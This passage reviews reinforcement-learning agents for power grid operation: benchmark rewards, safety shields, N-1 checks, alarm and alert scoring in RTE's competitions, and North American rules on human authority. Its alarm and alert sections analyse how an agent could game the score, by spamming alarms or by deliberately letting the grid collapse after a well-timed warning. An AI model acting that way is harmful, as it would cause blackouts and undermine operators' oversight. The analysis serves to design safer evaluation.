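where $d$ is 1 if the line is disconnected and 0 otherwise. A line at a loading of 1.3 contributes 0.3 and one at 0.9 contributes nothing, so an agent that maximised this number would try to overload lines. The accompanying text describes a penalty for overloads and a reward for spare capacity, and the successful agents did increase spare capacity, so the code is probably right and the formula wrong.

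The other problem is that the reward for agents that control power plants and batteries leaves out cost. The reward for topology tasks includes a cost term, although agents can hardly affect it there. For power plants and batteries, the researchers switched to a reward equal to 1 minus the average loading of the connected lines, because agents learned better from it. On the 118-substation grid, the best agent trained on this reward survived 0.67 of an episode, compared with 0.29 for doing nothing, but it had no incentive to choose a cheap redispatch over an expensive one. The results do not include the cost of its actions.

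### What the benchmarks still leave out

RL2Grid uses random line failures in place of the N-1 rule. Marchesini and colleagues want later environments to check every possible single failure, to use an adversary designed to find the particular agent's weaknesses, or both. A constraint could express the first option by counting, at each step, the single outages that would overload another line. Checking only lines would take 20 extra power-flow calculations per step on the smallest grid and 186 on the largest, where a four-week episode would need about 1.5 million. The follow-up still lacks explicit N-1 security and has Grid2Op's gaps in simulating fast changes and protective equipment.

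The simulated equipment is also more flexible than real equipment. In a real substation, operators cannot connect every element to every busbar, and the number of connections is limited. Engineers still disagree about how often they can safely operate a switch without wearing it out, yet RL2Grid treats topology actions as virtually free.

The researchers also consider Grid2Op's automatic disconnection of overloaded lines unrealistic, because real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating. One remedy they suggest is to attach a system cost to overloads that the agent fails to clear. If that cost went into the reward, the designer would again have to decide how much redispatch is justified to prevent an overload, a choice the constraint was meant to avoid.

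## Checking each action before it is carried out

RL2Grid applies its constraints during training, and the trained agents still violated them. A designer can also add protection outside the policy, with ordinary code that controls when the agent may act and which of its actions reach the grid. This code works the same way regardless of the reward used to train the agent.

### Acting only near a limit

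The simplest protection lets the agent act only when the highest line loading exceeds an activation threshold, as in RL2Grid's idle rule. A winner of the 2019 competition introduced the idea, and van der Sar and colleagues report that every later competition agent used it. The threshold averaged 0.93 and was slightly higher on larger grids.

The table shows the share of steps that the agents survived on the 14-substation grid at each of four thresholds, with the same threshold applied in training and in the test.

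| Threshold | No opponent | Opponent in training only | Opponent in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 45.0% | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| 0.90 | 68.4% | 22.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.95 | 87.3% | 57.9% | 5.7% |
| 0.99 | 97.1% | 81.0% | 7.0% |

Agents that stepped in later survived longer, even against an opponent, where one might expect early action to help. This is probably because many of their actions did harm. Without an opponent, a controller that did nothing survived 20.9% of the steps, so the agents in the middle column with a threshold of 0.80 did much worse than no agent at all. Agents trained at 0.95 without an opponent survived 19% of the steps when run at a threshold of 0.80 and 96% when run at 0.99, with nothing else changed. Part of that gap arises because the agents had never practised at loadings below 0.95.

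A high threshold therefore protects the grid from a weak policy, as it did for the example agent in the 2022 competition. The test measured survival, not N-1 security, so it doesn't show that waiting until 0.99 is secure. A threshold of 0.99 isn't always best for survival either. When van der Sar and colleagues combined their best settings without an opponent, lowering the threshold to 0.95 raised survival from 96.9% to 98.2% and cut the share of overloaded steps from 0.013% to 0.003%.

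They also tested a rule like RL2Grid's recovery rule, which returns split substations to their original, or reference, topology whenever the highest loading is below a second threshold. The program simulates each possible return and carries out the best one if it improves on the current action. In tests without an opponent, the rule raised survival from 87.3% to 94.2% at the best pair of thresholds, 0.9 in training and 0.95 afterwards. It needed only three or four returns per episode of about a month.

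Agents that had trained with the rule at 0.9 and then ran without it survived only 58.9% of the steps, far fewer than agents that had never had it. They had learned to rely on the rule to undo their splits. If a control room adopted such an agent, a fault in the rule's few lines of handwritten code could make the agent perform much worse, even though its learned policy had not changed.

### Simulating an action first

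In the second 2020 competition, the top ten teams on both tracks all simulated actions before choosing one. Marot and colleagues report that the learning agents all used their policies to propose several actions and the simulator to select from them. They infer that the teams did not fully trust the policy's choice.

Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* shows how to check an action before carrying it out, using a function that predicts the grid's next state. In one example, the agent tries each action on a shortlist, simulates the next three steps and takes the action with the best score. The prediction uses forecasts of consumption and generation, but according to Grid2Op's source code, there is no single way to forecast which lines will be available. If lightning or an opponent takes out a line in the meantime, the simulation will have tested the action on a grid with that line still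 in service.

A second tool in Grid2Op lets an agent chain predictions, for example to test whether the grid would cope with 5% more consumption. The tool does not simulate the opponent, the waiting times between actions or the automatic disconnection of overloaded lines. A check built on it would therefore detect an overload but not reproduce the cascading failure that follows.

The simulated action must also be the one the environment carries out. Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, found that after a line disconnected, Grid2Op rejected every prepared topology action at the substations on either end of it. The actions were invalid because each one also assigned the disconnected line to a busbar. The agent therefore lost many of its options just after an outage. When the researchers removed those assignments, the average competition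 score of one existing agent rose from 37.1 to 39.4.

Simulating actions before choosing one takes time. In van der Sar and colleagues' tests, a controller that simulated all 133 of its actions needed 370 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 2 for a learned policy. On a grid with 36 substations and almost 67,000 actions, Dogoulis and Cordy used their network's risk predictions to narrow the choice to 512. Their method took 0.9 milliseconds per step on average, compared with 184 for simulating every action, and earned 94.6% as much reward. All of these times are short enough for an agent that acts every five minutes, but they become a problem when the program has to repeat each simulation for every possible line failure.

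### A shield that vetoes actions

A controller that picks the best of several simulated actions may still pick one that overloads a line, if all the others are worse. A shield forbids such actions outright. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested one on Grid2Op. At each step:

1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. The shield simulates the grid one step ahead with that action.
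3. If the highest predicted loading is within a threshold, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the shield vetoes the action and substitutes a fallback.

Malik trained the policy on a reward that penalised overloads and collapse, but did not train it to satisfy the shield. Malik also tested a two-level agent, in which the policy sets a goal for the topology and a lower layer turns that goal into actions. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps. Malik trained the agents on the 14-substation grid and ran them on the larger grid without retraining.

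| Test | Agent | Steps survived | Average peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, no outage | No shield | 164.3 | 0.92 | – |
| | Shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | – |
| 14 substations, one line out | No shield | 50.4 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Two levels and shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid | No shield | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Shield only | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
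| | Two levels, no shield | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Two levels and shield | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

With a line out, the shield tripled survival, a large effect even for 20 episodes. But the shielded agent's peak loading still averaged 1.14, although Malik describes the shield as enforcing the limit regardless of the policy. Losing the line may have overloaded others before the agent acted, and blocking a bad action does not clear an existing overload. The agent also kept proposing forbidden actions, about one every seven steps.

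The two-level agent did best, but the shield is very unlikely to be the reason. It intervened only about five times in 20 episodes, and Malik did not test the two-level agent without a shield under the same outages. On the larger grid, every version survived all 200 steps, so survival did not show which was better. The plain agent without a shield had nearly the lowest peak loading there.

Two hundred steps is 16 hours and 40 minutes, less than one daily cycle of consumption. Van der Sar and colleagues' do-nothing controller survived roughly 1,700 steps on average on the same 14-substation grid. Malik's agent without a shield averaged 164 of 200 steps with no outage, so it was probably worse than no agent, though Malik did not include doing nothing as a comparison. This may be because the agent could only disconnect a line or do nothing, according to the paper's appendix. The shield may therefore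 have helped mainly by stopping the agent from taking lines out of service.

The main text describes a wider choice of actions than the appendix, including redispatch, and a different shield. The shield's threshold is typically 1.0 in the main text and 0.98 in the appendix. Its fallback in the main text is the permitted action that changes the fewest controls relative to the proposal, while in the appendix it is to do nothing. It is unclear which shield produced the results. The number of episodes is also small: 30 without outages, 20 with them and, by the paper's default, five on the larger grid. Two tables for the same agent on that grid give different veto counts, 10.0 and 12.4 per episode.

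### An action that passes and a veto that harms

Suppose the three parallel lines from the discussion of the N-1 rule, which have limits of 100 megawatts each, now carry 60 each. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each, so the grid is secure. The agent proposes a topology action that relieves another part of the grid but puts 70 megawatts on each of the three lines. The shield predicts a loading of 0.7 and allows the action. If a line then fails, the other two will carry 105 megawatts each, which exceeds their limits.

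The check would also pass an action that put 95 megawatts on each line, even though the failure of one line would then raise the loading of the others to 1.43. Lowering the threshold would not solve this, for the same reason that it would not fix a loading-based reward.

Doing nothing can be the wrong fallback once a line has failed. Suppose the two remaining lines are loaded to 1.05 times their limits, and clearing the overload takes changes at two substations. Grid2Op allows changes at only one substation per step. The first change would lower the loading to 1.02 and the second to 0.98, just before the lines would trip on their third overloaded step.

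| Step | Without a shield | With a shield that falls back to doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Second | 1.02 | First change vetoed, 1.05 |
| Third | 0.98 | First change vetoed again, both lines trip |

The shield blocks the first change because a loading of 1.02 is over the limit, even though the alternative is worse. Malik's other fallback, choosing the nearest permitted action, does not help if no single action brings the loading under the limit.

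Hassouna and colleagues' basic agent has a similar rule. It carries out the first action that brings the highest loading below 0.9 and otherwise does nothing. Read literally, the rule makes the agent ignore an action that would lower a loading from 1.2 to 0.92. Doing nothing was far from safe on their 118-substation test grid, where a policy of never acting survived a median of 229 out of 2,016 steps.

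A better rule compares each action with doing nothing and accepts the action if it leaves the grid less overloaded. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) uses this kind of comparison for busbar failures. Its program searches for better topologies and rejects any that would make the overloads after a busbar failure worse than they would be with the starting topology.

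### Checking every single outage

To test an action for N-1 security, a program has to simulate it together with each possible failure. In *Managing power grids through topology actions*, Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023) combine each topology action with the disconnection of one line at a time, predict the line loadings and record the highest. They then prioritise the actions for which this highest loading is smallest. In the three-line example, the action that the shield let through has a highest loading of 1.05 under this check.

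Hassouna and colleagues added such a check to an agent that had learned by imitating a simulation-based controller. For each of the policy's ten highest-ranked actions, the agent calculates the worst loading that any single line failure would cause, then chooses the action for which this is lowest. If all ten would leave an overload after some failure, the agent goes back to comparing them with every line in service. This fallback ignores how severe the overloads would be, even though a worst loading of 1.01 after a failure is much less dangerous than one of 1.8.

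The check raised the average competition score from 43.8 to 44.4, while the median fell from 44.0 to 43.5. The standard deviation was more than three points across 20 sets of runs, so this is weak evidence of any effect on the score. The evidence about security is even weaker, because the researchers did not report how often the grid was N-1 secure. Like RL2Grid's rules, the check could miss security problems at lower loadings, because it ran only when a line's loading exceeded 0.9. It also left out one line whose loss always causes a cascading failure within three steps. Including that line would have made every action fail the test, but a transmission system operator could not ignore such a contingency.

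Checking only the ten shortlisted actions keeps the computation manageable. The agent could choose from 2,030 actions, and the check covered 185 lines, so testing everything would take about 376,000 power-flow calculations. At the speed of van der Sar and colleagues' controller, roughly 2.8 milliseconds per calculation, that would take 17 minutes, and each calculation would take longer on a grid this size than on theirs. Checking ten actions at the same speed takes about five seconds. For a network with about 10,000 lines, *Optimization of computational budget for power system risk assessment* (2018) reports that checking one topology takes about 10,000 calculations for single failures and about 50 million for all pairs of failures.

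A simpler model of the grid makes the check much faster. The direct-current approximation treats flows as proportional to the power that plants and consumers put in and take out. Under this approximation, the flow on line $\ell$ after the loss of line $k$ is

$$f_\ell^{(k)}=f_\ell+D_{\ell k}\,f_k.$$

Here $f_\ell$ and $f_k$ are the flows before the failure, and $D_{\ell k}$ is the share of line $k$'s power that moves to line $\ell$. For three equal parallel lines with no other route, that share is one half, so the flow on each remaining line after a failure is 70 + 0.5 × 70 = 105 megawatts. The shares depend only on the topology, so a program can calculate them once and then test each failure with a multiplication and an addition. Westerbeck, van Dijk and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated DC loadflow solver for topology optimization*, ran this kind of calculation on graphics processors at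 billions of power flows per second.

Because the approximation cannot calculate voltage magnitudes, the 2026 program by Westerbeck and colleagues works in two stages. It uses the approximation to search tens of thousands of topologies per second, then tests some of the best with a full power-flow calculation. The process takes less than 15 minutes. The grid failures it considers include those of generators and pylons as well as single lines. It leaves out short-circuit currents and stability after a disturbance because they would take too long to compute. Operators are expected to study these where necessary.

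### Guarantees and their assumptions

All these checks test particular actions against particular forecasts. For some properties, a designer can prove that no permitted action will violate them.

The easiest property to guarantee is that the grid stays connected. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), de Mol, Barbieri and colleagues removed every configuration that would leave a load or generator connected to only one line, so losing a line cannot directly cut off a load or generator. But this check would still allow two substations to be joined to each other by two lines and to the rest of the grid by only one, and losing that one line would cut off both substations.

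Westerbeck and colleagues' 2026 program uses a stricter test from graph theory. A bridge is a line whose loss would split the grid, and a standard algorithm finds every bridge in a given topology. The program removes any disconnection or substation change that would split the grid, either immediately or after a failure on its list.

This test applies to each action on its own. Suppose three lines supply a town. Disconnecting any one of them leaves two, so each disconnection passes, but carrying out two of them leaves the town dependent on a single line. The program therefore has to repeat the test on the combined topology. The test also doesn't check loading, so it would pass a disconnection that leaves the two remaining lines connected at a loading of 1.05.

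A guarantee about loading is possible for redispatch, because under the direct-current approximation every flow changes in proportion to the plants' output. If the policy proposes a redispatch $\tilde{x}$, a program can replace it with the nearest one that respects every limit:

$$\min_{x}\;\lVert x-\tilde{x}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \left|f_\ell^{(k)}(x)\right|\le F_\ell\ \text{ for every line } \ell \text{ and outage } k.$$

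$F_\ell$ is the limit of line $\ell$. The constraints also cover the case with no outage, the balance between generation and consumption, and what each plant can do. Mathematicians call this a projection onto the safe set. Standard solvers find the exact answer, and every solution is provably safe because it satisfies the constraints by definition. The method in Malik's main text uses a similar formula but searches only a small prepared list of actions, so it could miss a safe one.

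With 70 megawatts on each of the three lines, the total has to fall from 210 to 200 to be secure against one failure. If the agent proposes to shift 4 megawatts elsewhere, the projection raises this to 10, even if the agent's reward ignores N-1 security. However, the nearest safe redispatch may use an expensive plant when a cheaper one would also work, so either the agent's reward or the projection still has to account for cost.

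The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The approximation must be accurate enough, or the limits must include a margin for its errors. The forecast for the next step must be right, the list of outages must be complete, and the grid's actual topology must match the one the program uses. The guarantee does not cover voltage or stability. A safe action must also exist. If the plants can shift only 6 megawatts in five minutes, the example has no solution, and someone has to decide in advance what the program should do in that case.

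A check that looks only one step ahead can leave no safe action at a later step. Suppose the three lines carry 190 megawatts in total, with a secure limit of 200. Consumption adds 8 at every step, and redispatch can take off at most 6 more each time. The projection does nothing at the first step, when the total is 198. At the second step it removes 6, which leaves 200. At the third it would have to remove 8, which is more than redispatch allows. If it had removed 6 at every step from the start, the total would have risen by only 2 per step and stayed secure for five steps.

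A lasting guarantee requires a proof that every permitted action leads to a state where another safe action is available. One way to obtain this guarantee is to use a control barrier function, which measures the distance to the edge of the safe states and rules out actions that reduce that distance too quickly. Malik reports that a version of the two-level agent with this type of filter survived all 200 steps with a peak loading of 0.83, but the paper gives neither the function nor a proof.

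## Agents rewarded for calling the operator

An automatic check can block a bad action, but an operator has to take over when no safe action is left. In the 2021 edition of RTE's competition, agents could call for help by raising an alarm, and they earned points for the alarm if the grid failed soon afterwards. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes the design and the results.

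The competition drew 100 participants. Their agents ran a 36-substation grid for 24 separate weeks while an opponent took out one line about once a day, for two to eight hours at a time. The total score for each week was

$$\text{Score}=0.7\,S_{\text{cost}}+0.3\,S_{\text{alarm}}.$$

RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.icaps_2021_scores* takes the operating-cost part from the 2020 competition.

### Why the organisers wanted alarms

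Agents had completed more scenarios with each edition of the competition but were still far from perfect. Marot (2022), in *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations*, concluded that nobody would deploy such agents to work on their own and that operators would not trust them. ICAPS, the planning conference that hosted the competition, described the goal in its notice, *Learning to Run a Power Network with Trust* (2021), as an assistant for operators who "will still be responsible for managing the grid".

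An agent that fails in a third of its weeks could still be useful if it gave warning first. The operator would know when to step in and would not have to watch the agent constantly. The organisers thought constant watching might be physiologically impossible, and they compared the alarm to a self-driving car's request for the driver to take over.

The organisers worried that too many alarms would exhaust the operator's attention, and that too few would leave the operator disengaged and unable to tell what had gone wrong, or where, in an emergency. They limited the number of alarms with an attention budget and set a large penalty for a blackout without warning.

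### Spending the attention budget

Each alarm uses 1 unit of the budget, and an agent with less than 1 unit cannot raise an alarm. The budget regains 1.5 units a day, or 0.0625 an hour, up to a cap of 3. In this example, it starts at the cap.

| Time | Event | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 12:00 | First alarm | 2.00 |
| Monday 14:00 | Second alarm | 1.13 |
| Monday 16:00 | Third alarm | 0.25 |
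| Monday 20:00 | A line fails, but the agent cannot raise an alarm | 0.50 |
| Tuesday 04:00 | The agent can raise one alarm again | 1.00 |
| Wednesday 12:00 | The budget is back at its cap | 3.00 |

If the grid collapses at 20:40 on Monday, the agent receives the full penalty for a blackout without warning, even though it called the operator three times that afternoon. If it had raised only the noon alarm, it would have had 2.5 units left at 20:00.

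The budget is a crude model of attention. Marot and colleagues argue that a relevant warning strengthens the operator's relationship with the agent and an irrelevant one weakens it, but both use 1 unit of the budget.

### Timing, area and the penalty for silence

An agent that finished the week received 100 alarm points, regardless of how many alarms it had raised. An agent that lost the grid without a valid alarm received −200. For a failure with a valid alarm, the paper gives the formula

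$$S_{\text{alarm}}=100\left(1-\frac{|35-m|}{25}\right)F.$$

Here $m$ is the number of minutes between the alarm and the failure. The agent also had to name one of three areas of the grid, and $F$ is 1 if the cascade started there and 0.67 if not. If an agent raised several valid alarms, only the best one counted.

The organisers chose 35 minutes as the ideal warning because an operator needs time to study the problem. They considered an alarm in the last ten minutes too late to be useful, and an alarm more than an hour ahead not selective enough.

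The scores that Marot and colleagues report for individual weeks do not fit this formula. They fit a curve in RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*, a reward for training agents, which squares the distance from the ideal time:

$$S_{\text{alarm}}=100\left(1-\left(\frac{35-m}{25}\right)^2\right)F.$$

| Minutes of warning | Printed formula, right area | Curve, right area | Curve, wrong area |
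|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −200 | −200 |
| 15 | 20 | 36 | 24 |
| 25 | 60 | 84 | 56 |
| 35 | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| 45 | 60 | 84 | 56 |
| 55 | 20 | 36 | 24 |
| 60 | 0 | −200 | −200 |

The curve reaches zero at exactly 10 and 60 minutes, and the code treats a zero as if the agent had raised no alarm. Five more minutes of warning can therefore be worth 236 points at the edge of the window but only 4 near the middle. An operator's ability to respond probably doesn't change that sharply between 10 and 15 minutes.

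### What the leading agents did

The table shows the top five agents' average scores.

| Agent | Total | Operating cost | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| xd_silly | 57.45 | 59.80 | 51.94 |
| SupremaciaChina | 47.63 | 54.69 | 31.17 |
| maze-rl | 46.81 | 54.18 | 29.61 |
| IndigoSix | 33.75 | 45.57 | 6.17 |
| lujixiang | 27.90 | 42.21 | −5.50 |

Both leading agents finished 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of eight. An agent that finished 16 weeks and never raised an alarm would have averaged zero on this part, because its eight penalties of 200 would have cancelled the points for survival. Without its alarm points, the winner would have dropped to third place. (The paper's scores for individual weeks average about 55 and 41 for the top two, higher than on the leaderboard, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

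The winning agent raised an alarm to call the operator only when none of the plans it simulated cleared the overload. To find these plans, it searched for sequences of up to four actions, using a neural network to predict how actions would affect the spare capacity of the lines, and then simulated the best candidates. A handwritten rule prevented a second alarm within three steps.

SupremaciaChina's agent chose actions from a prepared list using rules and simulation. It decided when to raise alarms by checking for overloads and disconnected lines, and left at least five steps between alarms. A learned model also estimated how appropriate an alarm would be and could trigger one when its estimate exceeded 70%. In validation tests, adding this model to the rules improved the alarm score by a few points.

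The winner raised 0.63 alarms a day and the runner-up 0.78, which an operator could easily handle. The winner's budget was below 1 for only 1.5% of the time, compared with 10% for the runner-up. Most of the alarms were false, however. At that rate, the winner raised about 83 alarms over roughly 132 simulated days and announced five failures in time.

The agents were poor at locating the trouble. Of the nine failures they announced in time, eight earned only the reduced rate for the area. Random guesses among three areas would have been right about three times. Some of these alarms may have named several areas, which earns no bonus in RTE's code.

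In six of the seven failures not announced in time, the agent raised an alarm exactly ten minutes ahead. These collapses often came right after the opponent had disconnected a high-voltage line, so the agent would have had to raise the alarm before the attack. It could have done that only by recognising that the grid would not survive losing the line, which is the kind of weakness N-1 security analysis is meant to detect.

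### Earning points without helping

Marot and colleagues tested two simple alarm rules on their own agents. The first raised an alarm whenever a line was out and another was overloaded. The second also simulated the loss of each line the opponent could attack, and raised an alarm if the predicted overload was large enough. The table shows the number of successful alarms in 24 month-long scenarios. Neither agent completed any of the scenarios.

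| Agent | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing to the grid | 14 | 21 |
| Simulates actions and intervenes | 10 | 13 |

The agent that did nothing was easier to predict, because an overload while a line was out almost always led to failure. The other agent often fixed the overload after spending part of its budget on an alarm. If the 21 successful alarms had come at the ideal time but named the wrong area, the idle agent would have averaged 33 points for alarms, slightly more than the runner-up in the competition. But its operating-cost score would have been zero, so its total would have been only about 10.

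An agent could also collect points by covering a long period with alarms. Each alarm is valid for a failure 15 to 55 minutes later, so three alarms at 45-minute intervals cover every failure from 15 minutes to almost two and a half hours after the first alarm. An agent with a full budget could do this after every serious attack without estimating when the grid would fail. The budget limits how often this works, since regaining 3 units takes two days.

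False alarms carry no penalty beyond the budget they use, so the score does not measure how confident an agent is. An agent with budget to spare gains on average by calling the operator whenever there is any chance of failure, whether that chance is 2% or 80%.

An agent could score higher by causing a blackout. One that fails after a perfect alarm receives 100 alarm points, the same as one that finishes the week. In the example week from the discussion of the operating-cost score, each step of blackout costs €160,000 and one point is worth €2.3 million. Six hours before the end, the agent has already raised a perfectly timed alarm and has no budget for another. If it lets the grid fail now, it loses about 5 operating-cost points, or 3.5 after weighting. If it keeps going and fails later without a valid alarm, it loses 300 alarm points, or 90 after weighting. Letting the grid fail immediately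 gives the higher expected score unless the agent's chance of finishing is above about 96%.

RTE's training reward gives its minimum value unless automatic protection has disconnected at least one line, so an agent cannot collect alarm points just by cutting off a town. It could still collect them by leaving an overload alone until a line trips.

Marot and colleagues found no deliberate failures when they examined the weeks that the two leading agents lost. This is good evidence about those two agents, but their alarms came mostly from handwritten rules. An agent trained by reinforcement learning on the alarm score would have been much more likely to discover the incentive.

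### An alarm that nobody answers

An alarm had no effect on the simulated grid. No human responded, and the agent kept control until the week ended or the grid failed. The competition therefore measured whether an agent could predict its own failure, but provides no evidence that a warning would have helped an operator prevent that failure. It also did not test whether 35 minutes is the right amount of warning time, which would require trials with real operators.

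The score also gave agents no reason to prepare the grid for a handover. In one January week, SupremaciaChina's agent raised its last alarm 75 minutes before the collapse, too early to count, and ran out of alarm budget. It then took many actions that moved the topology far from its original state. An operator who responded to the alarm would have been studying a grid that kept changing. The winning agent survived the same evening with four actions. It failed 95 minutes before the end of the week, after giving 20 minutes' warning.

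If the simulation included a human operator who rescued the grid after every alarm, the agent would receive 100 points each time, whether or not it could have coped alone. Only the attention budget would discourage it from handing over problems it could solve. To tell whether an alarm was needed, the organisers would have to rerun the same situation without the operator.

Marot and colleagues concluded that the two agents were not yet trustworthy enough, because they were not selective about the time and place of failure and took too little account of the budget. They also thought the results validated their framework, since the teams had worked on alarms as well as operation. The results show that the weight of 0.3 was large enough to attract effort, but the competition did not measure whether operators trusted the agents.

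### From alarms to alerts

The 2022 score described by Serré and colleagues had no alarm component. The 2023 edition brought warnings back as alerts, which agents raised for particular lines to indicate that they might not cope if the opponent disconnected those lines. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* contains a training reward for this task. After each attack, the reward function checks whether the agent had already raised an alert for the line and whether the grid survived the next hour.

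| | Grid survives the hour | Blackout within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| No alert | 1 | −10 |
| Alert | −1 | 2 |

Unlike the 2021 score, this reward depends on the agent's confidence. If $p$ is the chance of a blackout after an attack on the line, an alert scores $2p-(1-p)$ on average and silence scores $-10p+(1-p)$. The alert is better when $p$ exceeds one in seven. Raising alerts for every line is no longer a good strategy, because the agent scores 2 points less than it would by staying silent each time it survives an attack. But alerts for lines that the opponent does not attack carry no penalty, so an operator could still face a long list of them.

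The incentive to fail is stronger than before. Once an attack follows the agent's alert, the agent gains 2 points if the grid blacks out within the hour and loses 1 if it saves the grid. It also gains 1 point for finishing the week and 1 for each later attack it survives without an alert. If it expects fewer than two more attacks, it earns more from this reward by letting the grid collapse. An agent trained on this reward would need a second one for keeping the grid running, large enough to outweigh the difference.

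The competition calculated its alert score with separate code, so the numbers may have been different. That score made up a quarter of the total, and Grid2Op did not let it fall below −300. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by Artelys, gives the top three results. Artelys says its own agent came first.

| Agent | Total | Operating cost | Renewables | Alerts |
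|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.1 | 61.13 |
| Second | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.1 | 48.97 |
| Third | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

Artelys took first place because of its score on alerts. The second-placed agent did better on both operating cost and renewables, but Artelys led by 12 points on alerts, which was worth 3 points in the total. In 2021, by contrast, the top five were in the same order on both parts of the score.

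The white paper does not explain how Artelys's agent chose its alerts. Grid2Op includes a simple example agent that simulates the loss of each line the opponent could attack and raises alerts for the worst cases. This resembles the organisers' second alarm rule from 2021 and makes the alert a partial N-1 check. Grid2Op's developers also list a package, LearningToAlert, with an algorithm for alerting a human operator at the right time.

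*RL agent failure forecast*, code from the AI4REALNET research project on AI for critical networks, trains a separate program to forecast when an existing grid agent will fail. Because the agent is already trained, rewarding accurate forecasts cannot teach the agent to cause the predicted failures. The forecaster would need retraining whenever the agent changed, since a new policy would fail in different situations.

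## Human authority over automatic control in law and guidance

An alarm helps only if the operator who receives it has the authority and time to act. Binding rules determine who has that authority on a real grid. Few of these rules cover software that acts on its own, and most official publications about AI in control rooms are advisory.

### The duty to act in North America

NERC's standard TOP-001-6 requires each transmission system operator to keep its area reliable "via its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions". Power plants, distribution companies and balancing authorities must follow those instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements, and they must say so if they cannot comply. IRO-001-4 gives the reliability coordinator, which oversees a wider area, the same duty to act or to instruct others.

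TOP-001-6 places the duty on the company and does not require a person to approve each action. Auditors may accept the settings of automatically switched equipment as evidence that a transmission system operator started its plan to correct an exceeded limit. The operator could therefore probably let an agent switch its lines without breaking this standard, though it would be responsible for the results.

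NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel. If an agent acting on its own sent a redispatch order to another company's power plant, the order would not be an Operating Instruction, so the plant would have no duty under TOP-001-6 to follow it. Market rules or a contract might still require the plant to comply.

Another standard, PER-003, requires transmission system operators to staff their real-time positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. The European guideline on system operation similarly bars anyone from working unsupervised in a control room until the transmission system operator has certified them. These rules require a qualified person to be present but don't specify how work is divided between that person and the software.

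TOP-001-6 also requires that operators have the authority to approve or refuse planned outages and maintenance of their control, monitoring and assessment equipment. If an agent counts as such equipment, an operator could refuse a software update during a storm. The standard doesn't mention a broader right to overrule the agent. When two sources give different operating limits, the transmission system operator must use the stricter one, so an agent could not rely on a looser limit than the control room's.

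None of the published rewards described so far includes a term for obeying instructions. If the reliability coordinator orders a line to stay in service, the agent might still earn more reward by switching it out. A large enough gain could outweigh a penalty for disobedience, so it is safer to remove that action from the agent's options until the coordinator lifts the order.

### Automatic actions that nobody approves at the time

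Grids already depend on equipment that acts without human approval, such as the relays that clear short circuits. In continental Europe, the plants that provide the fastest frequency reserve must deliver all of it within 30 seconds when frequency is off by 200 millihertz. If frequency falls to 49 hertz, relays begin to disconnect consumers, and by 48 hertz they will have disconnected roughly 45% of total load. No operator could make these decisions in time, so people exercise their authority earlier, when they choose and review the settings.

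Some of those settings exist to protect operators' ability to act. In *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2009), the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) proposed to approve a standard, PRC-023-1, for relays that respond to heavy line loading. According to the proposal, these relays should detect faults reliably without interfering with operators' ability to protect the system. FERC approved the standard in a final rule with the same title (2010).

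The North American standard's main criterion prohibits a relay from tripping a line at or below 150% of the current the line can carry for about four hours. If that rating is 1,000 amperes, the relay must not trip the line at 1,300, which gives the operator time to redispatch. Grid2Op disconnects a line loaded to 1.3 times its limit on the third overloaded step. An agent trained there learns to act before an automatic trip that engineers have deliberately set at a higher current on many North American lines.

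NERC has separate rules for remedial action schemes, which detect predetermined grid conditions and automatically take corrective action, for example by tripping a power plant, shedding load or reconfiguring the network. The PRC-012 standard requires the owner to submit a new or modified scheme to the reliability coordinator for review, and to resolve any reliability problem the coordinator identifies before putting the scheme into service. Planners must evaluate each scheme at least every five years. After a scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should have, its owner has 120 days to analyse what happened.

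A learned load-shedding agent would do the job of a remedial action scheme, but it fits the definition poorly because its designers choose a reward and a set of actions, and training determines which conditions lead to which action. A reviewer can work out when a conventional scheme will operate by reading its settings, but cannot do the same with a neural network's weights. Reviewing the reward alone would not show when the agent will act either, because training can produce poor behavior even when the reward is good.

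A more practical test can be adapted from PRC-012, which requires planners to check that the grid would still perform acceptably if a single faulty component made a scheme operate when it should not. The equivalent for an agent is to assume that it chooses the worst available action. Huang and colleagues' load-shedding agent could black out all three of its areas, about 400 megawatts, in half a second. If the grid could tolerate losing only 160 megawatts by mistake, a limit in ordinary code could block shedding beyond that amount. Reviewers could check the limit without understanding the agent's policy.

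### What the advice recommends

NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations in November 2024. The paper creates no duties, and NERC does not appear to have followed it with a standard on AI as a controller. NERC's proposals to FERC in November 2026 deal with data centres as consumers of electricity (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

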